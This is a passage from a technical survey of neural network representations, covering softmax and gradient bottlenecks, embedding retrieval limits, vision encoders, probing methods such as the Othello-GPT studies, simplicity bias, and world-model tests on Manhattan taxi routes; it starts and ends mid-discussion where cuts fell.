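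The bound covers only the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports that the low-dimensional structure persists over longer sequences of tokens. The output layer alone doesn't force this, so training presumably produces it.

### Words that can never come first

A token might also be unable to get the highest logit in any context. For example, if d = 2, four tokens could have the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (0, 0). For a context vector (x, y), their logits are x, y, −x − y and 0. The logits of A, B and C add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more. D can therefore never have a higher logit than all three, and its probability never exceeds a quarter.

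The same is true of any token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them (here the triangle ABC). Such a vector is a weighted average of the corners, so the token's logit is the same weighted average of the corners' logits, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Adding a constant to the token's logit can let it win. If 1 is added to D's logit, D wins whenever x, y and −x − y are all below 1.

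Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that no context vector can rank first. For most tokens, a quick search found a vector that did rank them first, and linear programming settled the remaining cases exactly. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had any unargmaxable tokens. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had some, all from one family of 32. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or noise. Only two were word stems, one of them "erecti", which came from rare or misspelt medical terms.

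The example with D is misleading because it has so few dimensions. A point easily falls inside a triangle, but among thousands of random points in hundreds of dimensions, nearly every point is a corner of the convex hull. With random weights and 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expect no token to fall inside the hull in more than about 30 dimensions.

Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, for any vocabulary size, some two-dimensional weights give the most likely token a probability arbitrarily close to the correct one. If the word vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each is a corner of the polygon they form, so any token can be the top choice. With 50,000 tokens, though, neighbouring vectors would be less than a hundredth of a degree apart, and their logits would differ by less than one part in 100 million, too small a difference for ordinary 32-bit numbers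 to represent.

The softmax bottleneck only weakly limits what real models can say. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for rather large m. The unavoidable errors can then fall on tokens that the model would hardly ever choose. A model also writes many tokens in a row, so it can use several words to express something it has no single word for.

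### The gradient bottleneck

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does the most harm during training. At each position, the gradient for the logits is a list of V numbers, one for each token. Each number is the token's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the token that came next. Backpropagation, which computes how to change the earlier weights, multiplies this list by the unembedding matrix, leaving only d numbers. Any part of the list at right angles to all d columns of the matrix is lost.

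In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the lost part made up 95–99% of the gradient's length. Because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, the surviving part has 14–31% of the original length, rather than 1–5%. A random subspace with the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (4,096 out of 128,256) would keep about 18%, so trained output layers seem to do little better than chance. Godey and Artzi found that a relatively small number of well-chosen directions hold 50–70% of the signal.

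It is debatable whether this counts as a loss. The missing part of the gradient corresponds to changes to the logits that no change to h could produce, so the earlier layers could not have used it. The gradient they receive is the exact derivative of the error. An experiment is needed to answer the more important question of whether the narrow output slows learning.

Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer layers, but forced the output through a bottleneck whose width ranged from 32 to 4,096. The widest model reached in 700 million tokens the error that the narrowest reached in 11 billion. But a narrow output also restricts which probabilities a model can express, so this comparison does not isolate the effect on training. The extreme widths are also unrealistic, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average benchmark score by only 0.55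 points.

To rule out expressibility as the cause, the researchers invented a language, SpamLang, in which every text repeats a single random symbol. Weights that can do this task exist for any number of symbols. A model with d = 576 learned to repeat the symbol when there were 16,384 of them, but with 131,072 it produced garbled text at every learning rate they tried. The training set always had 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary, of 1,024, but only about 300 times with the largest. This scarcity may account for some of the failure. The experiment would be more convincing if it also held the number of examples per symbol fixed.

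Averaging several softmaxes does not remove the gradient bottleneck, because the signal must still pass back through d numbers. Godey and Artzi tried three other remedies, and all slowed training.

### Search with one vector per document

Many search systems use the same geometry. An embedding model turns each document into one vector ahead of time and each query into another. The system then returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. Documents take the place of tokens, but a whole set of them must score highest, and there are far more possible sets than documents.

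Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on the number of sets. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores each member at least 2γ above every other document. Take two different sets S and T, with queries u_S and u_T. Choose a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. Then

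(u_S − u_T)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ

Since v_i − v_j has length at most 2, the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d, so the number of sets is at most (1 + 1/γ)^d. For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, this bound requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096 dimensions.

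Weller and colleagues then built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a made-up person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?" Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover almost all of the 1,035 possible pairs of those documents. Single-vector models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents when allowed to return 100, although the task looks trivial. With only the 46 relevant documents to search, they still could not solve it when allowed to return 20.

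Other kinds of system did much better. BM25, an old method that matches keywords, scored almost perfectly on the full dataset. When the researchers replaced the words in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while a neural embedding model's score fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

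Dimension cannot fully explain the failures on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents when they adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, and the models they tested had at least 1,024 dimensions. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, add that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any k documents, however many the collection contains.

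The reason is simple. Give each document its own number t and the vector (t, t², …, t^(2k)). To retrieve a set S, take the polynomial

−∏ (t − t_i)², with one factor for each document i in S

The polynomial is zero for the documents in S and negative for all others. Its coefficients, without the constant term, form the query vector. Four dimensions are therefore enough for the pairs in LIMIT. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that the number of dimensions needed grows with k and does not depend on the size of the collection.

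The drawback is that the scores may be almost equal. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) analyse a construction with 2k + 1 dimensions. For pairs out of 1,000 documents, its guaranteed margin is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which any rounding would destroy. But they also prove that a dimension of order k log(n/k) is enough for the best possible margin, about 1/(2√k). For pairs, going from a million documents to a billion raises this dimension by only about half.

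This also undermines the most alarming numbers from Weller and colleagues. According to Wang and colleagues, the largest achievable score gap in a big collection is about 1/√k for sets of size k, or 0.1 for sets of 100. The figure of 425 dimensions assumes a gap of 0.2, which cannot be achieved with any number of dimensions.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested directly whether geometry is the obstacle. They kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched for the vector that best retrieved the right documents for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, the vectors from this search retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than half and often retrieved less than a quarter. After further training on LIMIT, one model answered all the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of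 the right documents for new queries, although it had seen all 46 documents in training.

The 95% should be read with caution, because even random document vectors could pass this test. In 768 dimensions, the sum of two random unit vectors has a dot product of about 1 with each of them, and seldom much above 0.2 with any of 50,000 others. The test shows that some query vector would retrieve the right documents, but not that the document vectors hold the information needed to find them from a query. The failure is still one of learning, but part of it may be in the document vectors.

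Wikum and colleagues also construct a search task that a small network can solve perfectly but that many training methods cannot learn. Each document has a code, and each bit of the right code is the parity of some hidden subset of the query's keywords. A method that receives only slightly inexact averages of the data needs exponentially many of them to do appreciably better than chance, because nearly all the possible subsets produce the same averages. Under certain conditions, gradient descent is such a method. Ordinary algebra on individual examples recovers the subsets quickly. The task is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, but it shows that standard training can fail to learn content even when the network can express it and the data are sufficient to determine it.

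*Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) finds that performance improves with dimension according to a power law, with diminishing returns. Another approach keeps a vector for every token of a document, matches each query token to its most similar document token, and adds up the similarities. A model of this kind found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT queries after the same sort of training, but it has to store many more vectors. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) describes ranking tasks on which a single vector would have to be exponentially large to match this approach. Dimension does limit what single-vector models can retrieve, but LIMIT is poor evidence that today's models have reached that limit.

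### Tokens and letters

Tokenisation hides the letters of a text from a language model, although they can still be recovered from the tokens. The tokeniser is a fixed program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for that number. If "strawberry" is a single token, the model receives one vector, which contains information about the letter r only if training has put it there.

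Tokenization is reversible. A token's number determines its spelling, so a large enough table inside the network could store every token's letters. But the network has to learn the table more or less entry by entry, from text in which people spell words out or misspell them. In 2022 Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald trained probes on the token vectors of several language models to detect whether a token contained a given letter. The probes did well, and generally better for larger models.

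Older models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Tokenisation made the mistake likely but not inevitable. A model may not have learned the spelling, or may have learned it and failed to use it when counting. If the model first spells the word out in its chain of thought, each letter usually gets its own token, so the model can count the letters as separate symbols in its input.

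### Image encoders

Image encoding, however, can lose information permanently. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors. A small network converts these into the format of token vectors, and a language model processes them along with the text. Many such models use CLIP as the encoder, which was trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. Captions rarely mention details such as which way a dog is facing, so CLIP's training does little to preserve them.

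In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues tested the consequences in *Eyes Wide Shut?* They looked for pairs of pictures whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, had one below 0.6. They collected 150 pairs with differences that are obvious to people, such as the direction an animal faces. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered a question correctly for both pictures. People succeeded on 95.7% of pairs, Gemini on 40.7% and GPT-4V on 38.7%, while guessing would give 25%. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

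The results fit the idea that the encoder had lost the details, but they do not prove it. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and later layers can amplify a small difference. Google and OpenAI had also not published the details of their models' encoders. A wrong answer might mean that the detail was missing from the vectors, or that it was there and the language model did not use it.

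Testing the encoder on its own can separate these cases. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did this for six visual tasks in *Hidden in plain sight*. In one task, the model must pick which of four labelled points in one picture corresponds to a reference point in another. Researchers can get an answer from the encoder alone, without a language model, by choosing the labelled point whose vector is most similar to the reference point's. The full vision-language models often scored near chance, even though their encoders had the information.

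Fu and colleagues then tested whether the visual information was lost inside the full model. Probes trained at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so the information had survived. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little, while further training of the language model helped most. The models' choices also resembled those they made without a picture, which suggests that they were relying on patterns learned from text. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. The comparison does favour the encoder, because the researchers built the right way of reading its vectors into the test, while the full model had to work out the task from words. But that is a difficulty in using the information, which the probes could still recover.

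In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three models built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's vectors contain meaningful information that the language model can read directly, and that the language model can make up for some of what the vectors lack. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' results, since naming what is in a picture is much closer to CLIP's training than matching points is.

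Sometimes a model takes in information too late to make full use of it. Many vision-language models recall facts less well from pictures than their underlying language models do from text. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues explain this as a two-step problem in which the model must first identify who or what is in the picture, then retrieve the relevant facts. If the model finishes identifying the subject only in its later layers, that information cannot travel back to the earlier layers that normally do the retrieval.

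The reverse failure also occurs. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral models on tasks they do better from images than from text. Given the text, they fail to use visual representations that would help. Self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs, can reduce this failure, so at least part of the problem is that the models haven't learned to use these representations.

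If a language model retrained with the encoder fixed correctly answers questions about a detail in new pictures, the encoder must have preserved that detail. If the model still fails, the detail may be gone, or it may be there in a form that the retraining did not teach the model to read. This test requires access to the encoder's vectors, which the companies behind the strongest models do not release. So when one of those models misreads a picture, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the encoder dropped the detail or the language model failed to use it.

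## How can one tell that a network represents something in the world?

Fu and colleagues used probes to show that visual details survived inside vision-language models that failed to use them. Researchers also use probes to look for information that a network never receives as input, such as the positions of the pieces in a game when the input is only a list of moves. But a probe is itself a trained model, so it may succeed by working out the answer itself. It may also fail because the network stores the answer in a form that the probe cannot read.

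### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes a score for each possible answer c:

score_c = w_c · h + b_c

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b to predict the labels. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher judges the probe by its accuracy on examples it was not trained on. A yes-or-no property needs only one score, and a score above zero means yes.

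In the XOR network, for example, a linear probe on the two hidden units with w = (1, −2) and b = −½ gives the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) the scores −½, ½, ½ and −½. The score is positive exactly when XOR is 1. No linear probe on the original bits could achieve this, so the hidden layer must have transformed them in a way that a linear probe cannot.

Now suppose the probe has a hidden layer. It can compute XOR from the original bits by building its own AND unit, so a perfect score on the network's activations would not show that the network had computed anything. The same problem arises with real networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

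### Checking what the probe learned by itself

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task, called a control task, that it can solve only by memorising. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 possible tags. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so knowing grammar doesn't help. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

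| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the probe to 10 units barely affected its accuracy on parts of speech but made memorising much harder. Training on fewer examples or penalising large weights could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

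Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because probes can identify individual words more easily from it.

That explanation also reveals a weakness of control tasks. The random tag depends on the word's identity, which the representation contains, so success on the control task is not entirely due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that control tasks would rank as the least selective, although the paper's other experiments supported the opposite conclusion.

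The control must also test for the specific shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into another run will succeed. Copying works more often from early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers outperform it.

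The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. However, the property could be just as easy to read from the raw input. Two further baselines help check for this. One is the same probe trained on a network with random weights, and the other is a model trained on the input alone.

Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the second baseline into a scale. The floor is the best score that simple features of the input allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's result is then

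(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 1, a score of 0.8 is three quarters of the way up from a floor of 0.2, but no better than a floor of 0.8. Published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high scores don't show whether the chatbot represents its users.

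These checks test what the activations contain. Only causal interventions, such as editing an activation to change the probe's output, can provide evidence that the network uses that information.

### Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) combined probes, an untrained baseline and interventions in a study based on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

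The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where a player can place a disc, but the model received no information about the rules, the board or which squares were neighbours. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model, its error rate was still 0.02%.

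They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even random weights preserve much of the information about the moves, which is why probes on the untrained network got about three quarters of the squares right. The nonlinear probe was equally powerful in both networks, so if it had been computing the board state itself, it should have done about as well on the untrained one. The fall in its error rate from 25.4% to 1.7% therefore reflects what training did to the activations.

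To test whether the network uses the board representation, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed. They edited the activations at the latest move, in a middle layer and every layer after it, because later layers can otherwise restore the original board from unedited activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes more generally that editing one layer may not be enough to control a represented world, even when that layer is enough to read it.

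If the model uses the represented board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board. Measured against that board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. For 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is particularly convincing because the model cannot have learned the right answers for those boards from any list of moves.

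### Own pieces and opponent's pieces

Because linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it was linear when they labelled each square as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent, or empty, rather than as black, white or empty. With the new labels, the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% that the best nonlinear probe reached with the old ones.

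The original linear probes had a 20% error rate because of XOR again. They were trained to read a disc's colour, but the network represented whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can read m, and can read t if the network represents it, but only a nonlinear probe can multiply them.

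The simpler code made editing simpler too. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every layer:

h′ = h + αw

When they switched the owner of a disc, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the earlier method. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

The model probably uses its representation of the board alongside other methods to choose moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board became readable, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these endgames, with an average of only 0.112 errors.

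### What later studies added

Garg checked how much of the board one can predict without simulating any flips. A baseline model given only who had placed a disc on each square, and when, reached an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe for black and white reached 0.74, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. For own and opponent's discs, the baseline was 0.81 and the linear probe reached 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The strongest claim about Othello-GPT, that it represents the effect of flips, therefore passes this test only when discs are labeled as own or opponent's.

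A linear probe treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found a more compact description. Their probe learns one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each of the three states, and converts the activation into a matrix B. The score for state c on square s is

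r_sᵀ B f_c

This probe matched the linear one's accuracy of 99% with 58% as many parameters, and edits based on it produced almost no errors. The 192 linear directions can be calculated from this probe's weights. The separate directions found by ordinary probes may therefore each capture only part of a representation in which squares and owners are distinct components.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can exploit accidental correlations and reveal little about how the information is arranged as a whole. They retrained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to another's. The match was up to 99%, even without paired examples. They consider this considerably stronger evidence that the models have learned the board. This claim seems too strong, since models trained on the same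 lists of moves might resemble one another for reasons unrelated to a board, and the comparison involves no intervention. The models also did much worse when producing two moves in a row. After training on all the random games, their error rate was below 0.1% for one move but between 2.8% and 6.2% for two.

*MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. Directions from a probe trained on one version could edit the network's representation of the board in another nearly as well as that version's own directions, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. The angle between two probe directions is therefore a poor guide to whether they have similar effects on the network. Other work, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer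 and one attention head.

The claim that Othello models represent the board is one of the best-supported claims about learned representations. But it applies only to predicting legal moves, since Vafa and colleagues found that the models do not rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

### Places in a large language model

Othello is unusual in that the input determines the board completely, so researchers know exactly what a perfect representation would contain. Real-world knowledge is messier. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama-2, a family of language models, and trained linear probes to predict their latitude and longitude. With one row of activations per place in A and the true coordinates in Y, the probe's weights W minimise

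‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ controls a penalty on large weights. The results are usually given as R², the share of variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. For places around the world, R² was 0.88 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

These numbers are less impressive when compared with suitable baselines. Garg obtained 0.61 from the spelling of the names alone. For places within New York City, spelling gave 0.33, the smaller model's probe 0.22 and the larger model's 0.36. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used static vectors, which record the words that a name tends to appear near, with no further processing. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place name gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the smaller Llama-2 on the same places.

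Llama-2 contains more precise information about location than the Wikipedia vectors do. Half of its predicted locations were within 758 kilometres of the truth, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the vectors. But knowing only which country a place is in, and guessing the average location for that country, gives an R² of at least 0.96. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training data, every method predicted locations there less accurately than always guessing their average would have. The study supports the claim that Llama-2 represents where places are, at least roughly. It is much weaker evidence that Llama-2 has a single map of the world that would correctly position places in an unfamiliar region.

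### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week are represented as a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as are the months. A search for single directions would miss these circles. They defined such a feature as truly two-dimensional only if it cannot be rotated into two parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together.

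Suppose seven days sit at equal distances around a circle, and a linear probe must predict the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but six steps away in the numbering, so the best linear probe has an R² of only 0.66, although the position on the circle identifies the day exactly. A linear probe with a separate score for each day would be right every time, because each day is a corner of a heptagon. As in Othello, the low score results from how the probe's target was defined.

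A network may represent days or months in a clear circle without using that circle to calculate. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for arithmetic with days and months, because editing the circles changed the models' answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model adds ordinary numbers instead. Asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

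The evidence comes from copying activations between runs. When the researchers copied the relevant part of layer 18 from a run on "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from months into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct, and it never answered with a month. At the position where the model produces its answer, probes could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the two inputs.

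The two sets of results may be compatible. The circle is present where the model reads the word "August", so moving the point for August round to October could change which number enters the sum, even if the model does the sum without the circle. In that case the network would use the circle to identify the month but not to count forward from it.

Researchers also disagree about whether positions between the days on the circle represent times of day. Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early hour moves the representation towards the previous day and a late hour moves it towards the next, as if the circle recorded time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found such shifts too, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They also found that 99.8% of the variation with the hour lay outside the plane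 of the circle. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, whereas an equally large move in the direction that did vary with the hour shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the days as seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

A model's representations of the months may lie in a ring for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such shapes from how often words occur near one another. In vectors built from Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers had deleted all the data on how often months occur together. The same theory predicts that a linear probe can read coordinates in space or time from word statistics.

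### What a probing result licenses

If a probe scores high on new examples, well above the scores for an untrained network and for the input alone, that is good evidence that training put the information into the activations. The kind of probe that succeeds also shows roughly what form the information takes. The evidence is stronger if the probe still succeeds when the wording of the test changes. Garg re-examined probes for whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers reached an accuracy of 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier based on the text was at chance.

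Even so, the score doesn't show whether the network uses the information. A successful edit shows that it does, for the inputs and behaviour tested, but a large edit may disturb more than the intended property. To steer Llama's sums, for instance, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the relevant signals to ten times their normal strength.

A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information. It shows only that the probe did not find that label in linear form, so researchers should then try other labels and a stronger probe, with the controls that a stronger probe requires. If those fail too, despite plenty of training data, the information is probably absent or very hard to extract. Proving that it is absent requires finding two inputs that differ in the property but produce identical activations. For example, if a network stores only the number f₁ − f₂,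 that number is zero both when the two features are equally active and when neither is active. An edit to the activations that fails to change the output is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because later layers may have undone the change or the network may compute the same answer in another way.

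## Does training lead a network to the true structure or to a shortcut?

Probes and edits can show that a network represents the board in Othello, but they don't explain why training produced that representation instead of a shortcut for predicting moves. When many functions fit the training examples equally well, which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, which may or may not favour the true structure. A transformer trained on random taxi rides learned an accurate map of Manhattan, while one trained on the shortest routes learned a much worse one. Another transformer predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly but had learned little that helped it predict the forces on them.

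### The preference for simple functions

Neural networks tend to compute simple functions even before training. For example, suppose a single linear unit with two binary inputs outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise, and both weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. The unit always outputs 0 for (0,0). If both weights are negative, it also outputs 0 for the other three inputs. If both are positive, it outputs 1 for those three. If the signs differ, it outputs 1 for one of (1,0) and (0,1), and half the time for (1,1) as well. The number of inputs that give 1 is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

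*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that this result holds for any number of bits n, with every count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 equally likely. With seven bits, there are 128 possible inputs and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions. The random unit computes the function that always outputs 0 once in every 128 draws on average, whereas that function would almost never appear if all functions were equally likely.

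Larger networks have a similar bias. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) sampled random weights for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Every function that came up often was simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten its table of outputs. If training finds functions roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce them, it will usually arrive at a simple function that fits the data. That would help explain why networks with far more weights than examples can do well on new inputs.

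The bias depends on the design of the network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that the bias disappears in a "chaotic" regime, in which the layers amplify small differences between inputs. In the extreme case, all functions become equally likely.

The functions that are simple for a network may differ from those that are simple for a person. Networks outside the chaotic regime tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, so they are biased towards smooth functions. Parity takes one sentence to describe, but changing any one bit changes the answer, so this bias makes parity harder to learn.

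### What a good prediction score can hide

A program can score well at prediction without any information about the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, ignoring the game so far, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

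A model that gives exactly the right set of legal next moves after every possible sequence must also be right about all longer continuations. But a model can be nearly right at every step and still be badly wrong about the structure, because two positions may allow the same next moves and differ only many moves later.

The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. They use "compression" for the requirement that sequences leading to the same state allow the same continuations, and "distinction" for the requirement that sequences leading to different states allow different ones.

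### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on simulated taxi routes. They generated the routes from the pickup and drop-off points of real rides, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and then the directions, such as north or southwest. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and a larger one from 91 million random walks. Both almost always predicted a legal turn. For new pairs of origin and destination, the first model produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

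The other tests gave a different picture. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Even detours at 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route model's valid routes to 69%.

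The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a street wherever a route did not fit the real map. The result had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

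But a model may have a good map inside it even if the map drawn from its outputs is bad. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use the activations to tell, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there.

To test whether the model used this information, they took cases in which the taxi was at an intersection X, one move from its destination. They chose another intersection T, also one move away but on a different side, and edited the activations:

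h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

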